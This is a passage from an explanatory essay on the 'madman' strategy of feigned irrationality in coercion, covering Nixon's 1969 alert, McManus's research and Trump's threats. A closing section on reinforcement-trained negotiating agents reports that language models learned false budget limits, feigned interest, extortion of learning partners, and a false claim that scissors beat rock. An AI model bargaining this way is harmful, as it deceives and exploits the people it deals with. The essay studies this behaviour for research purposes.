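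Soviet forces could see some of the activity, and their navy noticed American ships in the Gulf of Aden. On 20 October the destroyer *Orleck* shadowed a Soviet merchant ship, the *Svirsk*, while a small drone filmed the crew watching. It is unclear whether any of this worried the leaders in Moscow. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Laird's staff were still asking around 20 October whether the Soviets or North Vietnamese had detected the tests. The CIA reported on 27 October that it saw no sign of "acute concern", although the Giant Lance flights had only just begun. Censors have removed most of the other US intelligence on Soviet reactions, and historians have found no mention of the alert in Soviet memoirs.

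Kissinger seemed unsure of success. On 20 October, he told one friend the chance was 30 percent and, 80 minutes later, told another that something he was doing had a 10 percent chance, according to the State Department editors' notes to Wheeler's *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1969).

### Vietnam or China

In 2011 the State Department published a volume of documents on the alert. Its editors had full access to the classified record but still found "no definitive explanation", as the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports. They offered two possible explanations: Nixon may have wanted Moscow to fear a nuclear attack on North Vietnam and press Hanoi to settle, or he may have wanted to deter the Soviet Union from attacking China after the two countries fought on their border in March 1969.

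The Chinese explanation is plausible. US intelligence reported that Soviet leaders were considering a strike on China's nuclear facilities, and in August a Soviet diplomat had raised the idea over lunch in Washington. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the United States "raised our profile somewhat" to show that it was not indifferent to these threats. Nixon said in a 1985 interview that he had to let the Soviets know he would not tolerate such a strike. Haldeman also described Nixon averting a Soviet attack on China, but in Time's account of his story, the signals that worked were a diplomatic approach in Warsaw and a deliberately uncoded message. Kissinger confirmed that the Soviets had considered a strike but denied Haldeman's claim that they had invited the United States to join in.

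The evidence for the Vietnam explanation dates from closer to the event. On 17 October, during the alert, Haldeman wrote in his diary that Kissinger had "all sorts of signal-type activity" going on to jar the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. He didn't mention China. The White House had asked the Pentagon to show Moscow that the United States was getting ready for any eventuality "on or about 1 November", the deadline Nixon had given Hanoi. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (Sagan and Suri, 2003) also treats the operation as a signal about Vietnam. Nixon may have welcomed an effect on Soviet plans for China, but the documents from that October point to Vietnam as the main purpose.

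Chinese forces went on alert themselves, either because of the American moves or because of Soviet responses to them. This was an odd result if the American alert was partly meant to protect China.

### Why Hanoi did not give way

For the alert to work, Soviet leaders had to notice it, connect it with Vietnam, believe that Nixon might lose control, and persuade Hanoi to make concessions. The first three steps were doubtful because the signal was ambiguous. Nobody told Moscow what the ships and bombers meant, and the planners had deliberately made them unthreatening. American historians with access to the secret files still argue about the alert's purpose, so a Soviet officer tracking destroyers had little chance of working it out. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, later remarked that the Americans put forces on alert so often that it was hard to know what it meant. History News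 Network counts this as a partial success in Moscow, but Soviet leaders had no particular reason to comply with a threat that puzzled them.

The last step was doubtful too, because Nixon overestimated how far the Soviets could or would use their influence in North Vietnam. He told Charles de Gaulle, the French president, that this influence was great and that the Soviets supplied 85 percent of North Vietnam's weapons.

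Hanoi also had good evidence that Nixon was constrained. Public demonstrations showed that a wider war would be hard to sustain at home. In private, Kissinger had made Nixon's act less convincing. In May he told Dobrynin that Nixon could accept any political system in South Vietnam if a "fairly reasonable interval" passed after an agreement. This suggested that the administration was looking for a way out, and Kissinger said it through the same channel he was using to try to make Nixon seem dangerous.

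Nixon then let 1 November pass without attacking, though a leader who really could not be restrained would probably have attacked. In Acharya and Grillo's model, sane leaders have to attack to pass for crazy.

A more convincing performance might have failed anyway. In Paris in December 1972, Hanoi's chief negotiator, Le Duc Tho, told Kissinger that the North Vietnamese sometimes thought the Americans would use atomic weapons. He said his people had already endured bombing equal to 600 atomic bombs, and that their children would continue the struggle. If Tho meant this, Hanoi preferred even a nuclear attack to giving way, and a more believable threat from Nixon would not have changed its choice. But Tho may have been exaggerating Hanoi's resolve.

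### Acting mad through a large organisation

A person haggling over a carpet, or an AI agent writing its own messages, can feign rage alone, but Nixon needed thousands of people to act out his, and most of them were careful professionals.

Some officials resisted the White House's plans. Laird had "serious reservations" about the mining feint and wanted to postpone the alert. Wheeler dropped the shadowing of Soviet ships to save money, but Kissinger and Haig had it restored. Other officers did more than the White House required, in ways that suited their own commands. Sagan and Suri conclude in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that the operation was only "loosely coupled" to the president's orders. Officers who didn't know what the signal meant also helped design it, because Wheeler had asked his commanders to suggest further actions.

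Keeping the purpose of the signals secret made their message less clear. In an outline plan from October 1969, which the National Security Archive has released, the planners wanted measures that would be obvious to the Soviets but still have a plausible explanation for the American public. Soviet analysts could accept that innocent explanation too.

The secrecy was never complete. In August 1969 two Senate investigators, Walter Pincus and Norman Paul, learned that the navy had shipped 1,000 mines to the Philippines. A captain there assured them that the exercises were routine, but they remembered that Nixon had talked during his campaign of mining Haiphong, and they soon took their concerns to the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, heard that advisers were urging Nixon to use a nuclear weapon against the North, and Kimball and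 Burr (2018) ask who could have told him. Such a leak can help a madman strategy if it makes the leader seem serious. It can also expose the preparations as a show, or rouse opposition at home before the threat has had time to work.

The greater danger was that the Soviets would mistake the alert for real preparations for nuclear war. The Pentagon had already scheduled High Heels, a worldwide exercise in which commanders rehearsed nuclear war by sending practice messages. A defense intelligence official warned that the Soviets might intercept a practice order to use nuclear weapons while they watched bombers stand down and ships go radio silent. Laird then confined High Heels to officials in the Washington area. Planners also rejected extra reconnaissance flights along the Soviet border for fear of an incident. Sagan and Suri call the alert "the worst of all worlds", because it failed to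 persuade anyone and still created a risk of accidental war.

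## How leaders thought to be mad have fared

Nixon never firmly convinced his opponents that he was mad, so his failure is weak evidence about leaders who do convince theirs. McManus chose four leaders whose rivals did believe in their madness, and used government papers, diaries and memoirs to find out what those rivals thought in private. She did not try to settle whether the leaders really were mad. One of the four gained a region without a fight, one gained nothing, and the United States attacked the other two.

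### Four leaders and their rivals

In 1938 Adolf Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where ethnic Germans lived. Britain's prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, lamented that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on one man who was "half mad". But after meeting Hitler, he told his cabinet he had seen "no signs of insanity". British officials came to think that Hitler could weigh consequences, but cared so much about the region that the losses from a war would not stop him. Their ambassador in Berlin wrote that Hitler's "sense of values is so abnormal that argument seems powerless". Chamberlain was certain that refusing Hitler's demand would mean war.

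Chamberlain also hoped that agreeing would bring peace. Hitler assured him that the Sudetenland was his last territorial ambition in Europe and that he wanted only Germans in the Reich. Chamberlain repeated this to his colleagues, quite likely with more confidence than he felt, because he needed their approval for a settlement. McManus points out that he would hardly have exaggerated this unless it mattered to them. Britain and France gave way that September. But Hitler could use the promise only once. When German troops marched into Prague the following March, his aims no longer looked limited, and Britain pledged to defend Poland.

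Nikita Khrushchev's rivals thought he had normal preferences and a dangerous temper. In November 1958 he threatened that within six months he would sign a treaty with East Germany ending American, British and French military access to West Berlin. The British ambassador in Moscow, Patrick Reilly, had described him as a normal human being who had lost a son in the Second World War. But John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, had said in 1956 that Khrushchev was drunk much of the time and might act "without a calculation of the consequences".

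The British were ready to make concessions. After their prime minister's visit in March 1959, Reilly warned that it would be hard to stay firm without provoking a "wild emotional reaction". The Americans were more sceptical. A State Department report that month described Khrushchev's mood swings as strategic, and Nixon, then vice president, came home from Moscow in July convinced that the volatility was an act. President Eisenhower took the danger seriously enough to help plan for war, but he thought a retreat would damage his country's standing too much. Khrushchev dropped the ultimatum in September 1959 without getting the Western armies out of Berlin. As Western officials got to know him, they increasingly suspected a performance, which is a problem for anyone who has to feign madness repeatedly before the same audience.

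British intelligence called Saddam Hussein "a judicious political calculator" in a 2002 profile, but also described him as a risk-taker who wanted to be remembered alongside Nebuchadnezzar and Saladin and would always seek more power. Officials under George W. Bush concluded that Saddam must be pursuing weapons of mass destruction, that nobody could deter him from using them, and that the United States would have to fight him sooner or later. He let weapons inspectors return in late 2002, but the United States invaded anyway. Bill Clinton's administration had judged that Saddam cared most about his own survival, so it chose to contain him. McManus treats this change in perception as one cause of the war, alongside the attacks of September 2001 and the Bush administration's readiness to intervene abroad.

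Muammar al-Qaddafi of Libya seemed to his rivals impossible to influence, and this reputation made killing him look more sensible than bargaining with him. American officials traded rumours that a venereal disease gave him bouts of madness, and the CIA judged that he was "not controllable". Ronald Reagan's administration approved covert attempts to remove him. In 1986, after a bombing at a Berlin disco, it launched air strikes on targets that included the barracks where he lived. The White House had prepared a statement calling his death "a fortunate by-product", but he survived and ruled for another 25 years.

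McManus concludes that extreme preferences on a single issue help a leader most because they give the target a clear choice between certain war and the hope of lasting peace. Khrushchev's temper created only some chance of war, which a determined government could accept.

Differences in military strength could also explain these outcomes. Hitler and Khrushchev commanded powerful armed forces, while Saddam and Qaddafi were far weaker than the United States. McManus replies that fear of Saddam growing stronger was itself a reason to attack him, and that Washington would have tolerated more from both Saddam and Qaddafi if it had not seen each provocation as part of a pattern of madness. That is plausible, but the two leaders whose madness seemed general were also the two weak ones, so these four cases cannot show whether weakness or seemingly general madness mattered more.

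### Counting the word "crazy"

In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a statistical study that goes beyond single cases, McManus measured leaders' reputations by counting how often news reports applied words such as "crazy", "insane" and "irrational" to them. The scores cover 1986 to 2010, and most leaders score zero. She classed the top 15 percent of yearly scores above zero as strong reputations and the rest as slight, because scores rise steeply at about that cutoff.

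Saddam has the highest total, followed by Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe. Tony Blair has a slight reputation for madness in nine years and George W. Bush in eight, but neither ever has a strong one. Abdalá Bucaram, a president of Ecuador nicknamed El Loco, has the highest score for a single year, so the count evidently includes some talk of madness that has little to do with starting wars.

The study covers two stages of conflict. In the first, other countries decide whether to challenge a leader's country. McManus found that a reputation for madness makes challenges more likely, although the madman theory would predict that fear deters rivals. In the second stage, a crisis is under way and one side has to back down. A reputation for madness rarely helped there either. Tufts University quotes McManus on the exception, which is that madness may help "when the reputation for madness is slight".

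Leaders earn these reputations partly by starting fights, which complicates the first result. A belligerent leader might attract both the label and the challenges without the label causing the challenges. McManus therefore accounted for the military disputes each leader had started in the previous five years. She also recalculated the scores without American news sources, since the American press may be quick to call its government's enemies mad. These checks help, but the counts cannot rule out that journalists start calling a leader crazy because they see a confrontation coming.

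### Why a madman's promises fail

McManus attributes the harm to doubts about the promise of peace that accompanies a threat. CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox*, the abstract of a later talk on her research, explains that perceived madness makes the threat more believable and the promise less so, especially when the reputation is very strong. This is a commitment problem because the leader cannot bind himself to leave the target alone after it complies.

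Suppose a country at peace is worth 100 to its government, and a neighbour demands a province that accounts for 20 of that. A war would destroy half of whatever the government still holds, leaving 50 if it kept the province and 40 if it gave the province away. If *r* is the chance of an attack after a refusal and *c* is the chance after a concession, refusing is worth 100 − 50*r* on average and conceding 80 − 40*c*.

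| How the leader appears | *r* | *c* | Refusing is worth | Conceding is worth | The target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sane | 20% | 0% | 90 | 80 | Refuses |
| Slightly mad | 50% | 5% | 75 | 78 | Concedes |
| Very mad | 90% | 70% | 55 | 52 | Refuses |
| Fanatical about this province only | 90% | 0% | 55 | 80 | Concedes |

The very mad leader makes more believable threats than the slightly mad one but still gains nothing. The leader who is fanatical only about the province is the most persuasive, because his threat is as believable as the very mad leader's and his promise is as believable as the sane one's. If a leader is equally likely to attack whatever the target does, as American officials came close to believing of Qaddafi, conceding is always the worse choice in this example, because the target loses the province and is no safer.

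An AI agent that convinced its counterpart it might do anything would face the same difficulty. For example, a supplier has little reason to cut its price for a buyer that may cancel the order anyway.

Countries near such a leader often try to get the missing promise in writing, through a nonaggression pact. Based on the same reputation scores and treaty records for 1986 to 2010, the estimated chance of two states signing one in a given year was about 0.2 percent when neither leader had a reputation for madness and about 1 percent when one had a strong reputation. A slight reputation hardly raised the chance. The link was weaker if the other country was far away or had many allies.

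Leaders thought to be mad have their own reasons to sign nonaggression pacts, which can relieve their isolation and make their ambitions look limited, as Hitler tried to do. But signing does not make their promise not to attack credible. Saudi Arabia signed a pact with Saddam in 1989, and a year later he invaded Kuwait. Hitler signed pacts with Poland, Denmark and the Soviet Union and attacked all three. Leaders with strong reputations for madness also joined more defence and consultation pacts, so their neighbours' fear cannot fully explain the treaties.

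A reputation for madness can also help a leader resist other people's threats, as in Schelling's example of Mossadegh. *Understanding the effect of madman leaders on economic sanctions* (Li, 2025) examines sanctions imposed by the United States, the United Nations and the European Union from 1989 onwards. Li argues that leaders with such a reputation are less likely to comply, partly because they want to keep it. The drawback is that the sanctions may then stay in place.

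### The fear of losing control

The madman theory assumes that targets fear what an opponent might do by accident or in a rage. In *The Madman Myth*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) looked for this fear in past nuclear crises. They start from Schelling's image of two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where a gust of wind might carry both over, and wait for the other to give in.

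Sechser and Fuhrmann studied 19 crises in which one side used nuclear threats to demand concessions. In almost all of them, leaders expressed little or no worry about stumbling into a war that nobody wanted. Khrushchev was an exception. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, he begged John F. Kennedy not to pull on the ends of a rope with "the knot of war" tied in it. Psychologists have found that people, especially those in authority, overestimate their control over events. A leader who feels in control won't make concessions to avoid an accidental war.

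They also compared success rates in more than 200 attempts at military coercion between 1918 and 2001. Countries with nuclear weapons got their way slightly less often than countries without them. This weakens the idea that a small chance of catastrophe is enough to make a government yield, although nuclear powers may make harder demands. It doesn't directly test the effect of seeming mad, because most of the leaders involved had no reputation for madness. Nixon's case is further evidence against the idea. The Soviet ambassador reported home on Nixon's "growing emotionalism", but Moscow still did not give him what he wanted.

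Survey experiments have given the theory more support. Researchers describe an imaginary crisis, change one detail for some respondents, and compare the answers. *Madman or Mad Genius* (Schwartz 2023) reports five such experiments, which found that a leader who seems mad has a limited advantage over foreign adversaries but loses significant support at home. Respondents risk nothing by giving way or standing firm, so the size of the advantage may be different for real governments.

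Seeming mad can lose a leader support at home, which can reduce the advantage it brings abroad. Schwartz writes in Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* that voters value competence and dislike having a leader who might be crazy. Foreign governments notice this and doubt that the leader will have enough support to carry out a threat or keep it up. Nixon said in 1973 that the American system throws madmen out, and Schwartz thinks this was a key reason Nixon hid his own madman act from the public.

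### Donald Trump's threats

In 2017, according to Schwartz, Trump told his trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, not to give South Korea a 30-day deadline for concessions but to tell the Koreans "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute". This is unusually direct evidence of an intention to feign irrationality, because Trump was planning both the impression and its effect. It doesn't show that all his erratic behaviour is planned. McManus thought it unclear how much of it was strategic, and advised Trump to show that his volatility had limits and to stop praising the madman theory in public. Trump didn't stop. The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) says he does "openly and regularly" what Nixon did in secret.

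Several governments have made concessions after Trump's threats. In his first term, Mexico acted more aggressively to stop Central American migrants after he threatened its economy. The political scientist Drezner acknowledges this in *The First Trump 2.0 Coercion Cycle*, but argues that Trump wrongly expected the method to work elsewhere. In January 2025, Colombia refused to accept deported migrants, then quickly backed down after Trump threatened it with tariffs. The Japan Times' *US big country, big economy, big stick* (2025) said the speed of Colombia's reversal made it "hard to argue against the tactic", but warned that economic coercion does not always work that way. After Trump announced sweeping tariffs that April, the European Union, Vietnam and Israel offered to lower trade barriers, and Britain soon agreed to a deal with limited concessions.

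According to an article from the Italian graduate school ASERI (2026), the case for unpredictability is that opponents can't prepare a counter-strategy, and the chance of a reckless move rises just enough to win something in negotiations. The political scientist Seden Akcinaroglu told the German broadcaster DW that even threats that seem empty can work if they intimidate. Trump carried out some of his threats, including the tariffs on China, Mexico and Canada and the suspension of military support for Ukraine.

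The same concessions would make sense even if Trump's counterparts thought him sane. Mexico and Colombia send much of their exports to the United States, so a calm president could also have frightened them with tariffs. Seitz and Talmadge (2020) studied earlier madman strategies and found that they usually fail. In *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* (2025), they credit Britain's concessions mainly to American economic strength. In their version of Chicken, the driver of the bigger car has the advantage even if both drivers are sober, because a crash would hurt the other driver more. Testing the madman theory would require comparing 2025 with the same year under a predictable president and the same economy, which is impossible.

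Trump also showed that costs could stop him. After markets fell in April 2025, he paused most of the new tariffs for 90 days, before any country had signed a deal. In May he cut the tariff on Chinese goods from 145 percent to 30 percent without a specific concession in return. Some on Wall Street began using the acronym TACO, for "Trump Always Chickens Out". By January 2026 he had carried out only about one in four of 49 tariff threats, according to Bloomberg's *Trump carries out one in four tariff threats* (2026), and he tended to withdraw the most dramatic ones.

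That figure is hard to interpret, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out either. The dispute over Greenland is a clearer case. On 17 January 2026 Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries that had said they would position troops there, and said the tariffs would rise to 25 percent by June unless those countries supported an American purchase of the island. He withdrew the threat four days later, while Greenland was still Danish. CSIS's *Why Economic Coercion Over Greenland Would Backfire* reports that American share prices had fallen 2 percent in a day. The political scientist Andrew Latham argues in Fortune (2026) that repeated retreats make a leader's unpredictability predictable, so it no longer frightens anyone.

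By late January 2026, investors and executives were mostly dismissing Trump's new threats, according to the South China Morning Post's *Donald Trump carries out only 1 in 4 tariff threats, 'Taco' study says*. However, the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Donald Trump, 'The Art of the Deal' and the 'TACO' myth* suggests that this can help him. If investors expect him to retreat, they buy shares as soon as prices dip, which makes it easier for him to stand firm. The drop over Greenland shows that this protection is incomplete, but an opponent who counts on the markets to restrain him could miscalculate.

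Trump's record on promises has been at least as damaging as his retreats. Seitz and Talmadge use Canada as their example. Trump has justified tariffs on Canada by citing low defence spending, fentanyl smuggling and unfair trade, so Canadian officials can't easily tell which concession would satisfy him. He also reopened a trade agreement he had negotiated in his first term. Canada retaliated, and in July 2026 he announced 50 percent tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian goods. CSIS's *Elbows Up* describes this as the escalation of an 18-month campaign of coercion.

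Many of the concessions Trump did win have had little substance. The Cato Institute's *Trump's Vaunted 'Trade Deals' Are Much Less than Meet the Eye* finds that many of the more than 20 deals his officials announced in 2025 were little more than press releases, and that some were never finished. CSIS's *The Emperor's Wardrobe Malfunction* notes that the agreements are not legally binding. Governments became slower to sign after the Supreme Court struck down the main tariffs in February 2026, and Trump has usually responded to delays with another threat.

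The 2026 war with Iran was a harsher test of the strategy. Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die" and later agreed to a ceasefire. AlterNet's *Trump's 'madman theory' backfires* relays two reporters' view that the ceasefire exposed the strategy's flaws, while some of his supporters had expected Iran's leaders to give way out of real fear. By August, the Washington Examiner was describing a pattern of further military action after each claim that peace was near. Even if Iranian leaders believed every one of Trump's threats, they would have had little reason to make concessions in return for his promise to stop.

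## Negotiating agents trained by reward

An agent trained by reinforcement learning could come to throw tantrums, or to refuse all compromise, because doing so happened to earn reward while it practised. It doesn't need an idea of why seeming mad would work, as Nixon and Trump both had before they tried it. Whether it learns such behaviour depends largely on the partners it practises with.

### How practice could teach a tantrum

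Suppose an agent usually settles for 5 points. In one practice game it happens to send a furious message and reject every offer, its partner gives in, and the agent gets 8. The training algorithm compares the 8 with the agent's recent average and makes such messages slightly more likely. If later partners also give in, the tendency grows. After thousands of games the agent may send furious messages and reject offers in every negotiation, although nobody told it to and it doesn't understand why this works.

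If the partner walks away instead, the agent gets 0 and the tendency weakens. An outburst that brings 8 or 0 earns more on average than a reliable 5 only if the partner gives in more than five times in eight. The most important condition is therefore a training partner that keeps giving in. The opponent in Acharya and Grillo's crisis game doesn't give in often enough for training to strengthen the pretence.

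The agent also has to try the behaviour before reward can reinforce it. It can easily discover stubbornness by chance, because it only has to repeat an offer. Feigning rage convincingly takes several unusual messages in a row, and a language model whose earlier training made it polite may almost never produce them.

Even if training produces tantrums, they may not be feigned, because an agent whose partners always give in has no reason to keep a calmer strategy that it could conceal. To learn to feign, an agent probably also has to meet partners against whom calm bargaining earns more reward, so that it keeps both strategies and switches between them.

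### Books, hats and balls

In an early experiment of this kind at Facebook, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017) had two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls by exchanging typed messages. Each player knew only its own values for the items, which added up to 10 points. If the players failed to agree, both got nothing.

The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluently but compromised too readily. They then let a copy practise against the original and rewarded the copy for its score. They kept the original fixed because the models' messages drifted away from human language when both learned. Before each message, the strongest agent also drafted ten candidates, simulated how the conversation might continue after each, and sent the one with the best expected score.

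| Agent | Partner | Deals reached | Agent's score per deal | Agent's score over all games | Partner's score over all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Imitation model | 87.9% | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Reward training and planning | Imitation model | 94.4% | 8.8 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Imitation only | Humans | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Reward training and planning | Humans | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

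The strongest agent bargained harder with people than the imitation model did. Its conversations lasted 7.2 turns on average, compared with 5.3, and it tended to rephrase the same demand at every turn. This worked on the compliant model it had practised with, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. The agent averaged 8.0 points per deal but closed 57.2 percent of its negotiations, short of the roughly 59 percent it needed to match the imitation model's overall average of 4.7 points. Its toughness therefore did not raise its overall score, but lowered its human partners' scores by 1.6 points each, much as the pretence in Acharya and Grillo's model hurts the target without helping the pretender. Against people, an agent that used planning without reward training scored 5.2 points, and one that used reward training alone scored 4.3.

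The agent also learned to feign interest in things it didn't want. In one game, each hat was worth 5 points to the agent, while the books and the ball were worth nothing. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the human refused, it conceded the books, took both hats and scored the full 10 points.

This trick meets the origin condition because nobody programmed or requested it. It arguably meets the purpose condition too, since the planner picked messages for their predicted effect on the other side. But the agent concealed what it valued rather than its ability to reason, so this is ordinary bluffing. The repeated demands are harder to classify. The agent could compromise, as it did in some other games, but it never pretended that it couldn't.

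The agent did look erratic in its habit of beginning a message with "deal" or "I agree" and then making a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it learned this from human conversations, in which people rarely kept bargaining after such words. If so, the agent used the words because it predicted that they would get its offer accepted, and it looked unreasonable only because that prediction was wrong.

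A tough bargainer can do well in a single sale, but in some games it also needs allies. Cicero, Meta's agent for the strategy game Diplomacy, reached human-level play in 2022 by combining a language model with strategic reasoning. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) contrast Cicero with agents that haggle over a price, because Diplomacy's seven players talk to coordinate plans as well as to compete. An agent that scared off its partners would lose their help.

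### Language models that haggle

Liu and colleagues returned to haggling with a much more capable model. They trained a language model with 30 billion parameters to buy products from an untrained copy of itself. Each buyer had a secret budget and each seller a secret cost. The buyer's reward for a deal was

(budget − price) / (budget − cost),

which is its share of the money there was to bargain over. It got 0 for no deal and −1 for offering more than its budget. The experimenters also prevented the seller from selling below cost, so some demands could never succeed.

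In the first 12 rounds of training, the buyer learned to open with very low offers. Between rounds 12 and 20, it made these offers too low, argued at length, and lost more deals than at any other point in training. It then raised its opening offers until sellers engaged again. It became more aggressive from round 30, but still closed about 90 percent of the deals that were possible. Refusing to concede didn't last as a strategy on its own because the seller wouldn't give in to it.

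In one test the buyer had $56 to spend on a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. It offered $10, then $25, then $30, and added, "I can go no higher." The buyer noted in its private reasoning that the seller's last price of $35 was still within budget, and called the $30 offer a "strong pressure point". The seller took the limit at face value in its private reasoning and accepted. The buyer earned 79 percent of the difference between its budget and the seller's cost. Before training, the same model had offered its whole $56 on its second turn and earned nothing.

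The buyer's limit was false, and its reasoning shows that it meant the offer to put pressure on the seller. But having only $30 to spend isn't irrational, so this too is a bluff rather than feigned irrationality. It isn't a very good imitation of Abreu and Gul's stubborn type either, because the buyer had already raised its offer twice. Training wasn't needed to produce the tactic, since earlier in the same conversation the untrained seller had claimed, also falsely, that it couldn't go below $30.

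Over the whole test, the trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.77, compared with 0.40 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.41, and it reached a deal in only 75 percent of its negotiations. That reward was still more than twice what GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer against the same seller, so the trained buyer had learned more than the weaknesses of one partner.

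In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) then trained a seller to face three buyers at once. They used their trained buyer for all three, so the seller practised against opponents that had learned to bargain hard. The seller could send seven messages in total and no more than three to any one buyer. Its reward was its share of the difference between its cost and the list price.

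At first the seller went below cost, against its instructions, in about a quarter of its games. It learned to stop, then to close more deals at almost no profit, and only later to hold out. In one game it was selling a stroller caddy with a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75. It told the highest bidder, "I cannot accept less than list price." That buyer raised its offer from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. The untrained model had sold the same product for $19.

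This seller comes closer to feigning stubbornness than the buyer does. It repeated one price as if it could not go lower, then lowered it. When it first refused, it reasoned privately that the list price would "push for profit", so it was hiding its flexibility to influence the buyer, and nobody had told it to. But it hid only how low it would go, rather than its ability to weigh an offer. Shops normally insist on the list price, and a buyer who believed the claim would not have thought the seller irrational.

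This seller also had less to lose by holding out than most bargainers would, because it could turn to another buyer if one refused, while the buyers had no other shop to go to. Across the test products, the seller closed 83 percent of its games and took 70 percent of the available profit on those deals. GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort closed 68 percent and took 18 percent. With five more varied buyers, the trained seller lost more sales than GPT-5.1 but still earned more overall.

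The two studies describe models using extreme opening prices, false limits and patience, but not threats or displays of anger. Training would have favoured threats and anger if they had worked. The models may have tried them too rarely for training to reinforce them, or calm firmness may have earned more reward.

### Extorting a partner that learns

The partners in these experiments stayed fixed while the agent learned. In opponent shaping, the partners learn too, and researchers reward the agent for steering what they learn. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the payoff table, the first number in each cell is player A's payoff.

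| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so two players who think only of that round get 1 each. In a long series of rounds, A can do much better by following a fixed rule. Suppose A defects whenever B defected in the previous round, and cooperates with 60 percent probability whenever B cooperated. If B always defects, both players average 1. If B always cooperates, B averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8, and A averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4.

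B therefore does best by cooperating every time, even though A gains three times as much from it as B does. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered the family of rules behind this kind of extortion in 2012. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) notes that it is still in a learning agent's interest to give in, unless the agent realises that its opponent can change too, and punishes the extortion.

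The extorter resembles Abreu and Gul's stubborn type because it gets its way by leaving all the adjusting to the other side. When B is cooperating, A could defect and take 4 in the next round. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) explains that an extorter gives up such gains to keep rewarding and punishing its opponent. If both players understand this, each may wait for the other to yield, and both then score badly.

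Learning agents can learn extortion on their own. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents that practised against simpler learners learned rules that closely matched the extortion strategies.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tried the method on a small language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. Two copies of the model played each other in blocks of 20 rounds. The researchers updated one copy, the learner, after every block and the other, the shaper, only after every five blocks, so the shaper's reward included the effects of how its moves had changed the learner.

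In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and earned 1 each. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper averaged 3.96 and the learner 0.10. This is worse for the learner than extortion, where the victim at least gains by yielding. The learner could have earned 1 or more by always defecting, but the shaper reduced its own cooperation so gradually that the learner kept cooperating for almost nothing, which a partner that understood the payoffs would not have done.

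The researchers also tested Chicken, with payoffs of 3 for driving straight at a driver who swerves, 1 for swerving alone, 2 each if both swerve and −5 each for a crash. Two ordinary learners averaged 2 each, because it was random which of them learned to swerve. The shaper averaged 2.98 and its partner 1.01. Early in training, reward alone led the shaper to almost stop swerving, as if it had thrown out its steering wheel, and the learner adapted by swerving.

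Each move was a single letter, so the agents couldn't talk and the shaper could pretend only through its driving. Training rewarded it for influencing its partner, but the results don't show whether it was hiding an ability to swerve. One test would be to put the trained shaper against a driver that never swerves. If the shaper learned to give way within the game, it had been concealing some flexibility, whereas if it crashed every time, it really was stubborn.

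### When the partner hits back

If two extorters both follow the 60 percent rule and neither changes it, each cooperates less often than the other did, until neither cooperates and both earn 1. But Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that extorters that keep learning can end up cooperating.

The Google researchers used small models that remember the earlier moves of a game. They first trained an agent against many simple fixed strategies, so that it learned to work out its partner's strategy during play and adapt. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it, and the second learned to extort the first. Finally, they trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both gradually did.

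The agents needed varied partners to learn to cooperate. Those that practised only against another learner, or were told at the start who their partner was, ended up defecting. An agent that has seen only one kind of partner has little reason to learn to adapt, and an extorter can't exploit a partner that doesn't adapt.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing whether the partner has to give in. In each round, two agents privately received rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand valued every coin at 10, and the other valued every coin at 1. Each sent one message and then proposed how many coins to keep. Their combined payoff was highest when they were honest and gave the coins to whoever valued them more.

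The researchers rewarded a language model with 7 billion parameters for its own score and trained it against a fixed copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit its partner. In some games it held scissors against rock, falsely claimed that scissors beat rock, and asked for the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B complied.

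The team then trained a new agent in the same way against a different partner, a model that responds to cooperation with cooperation and to greed with greed. This agent learned to cooperate because exploiting its partner no longer increased its reward. Since the game and the form of reward were the same, the first partner's readiness to give in most likely explains why deception was rewarded only in that case.

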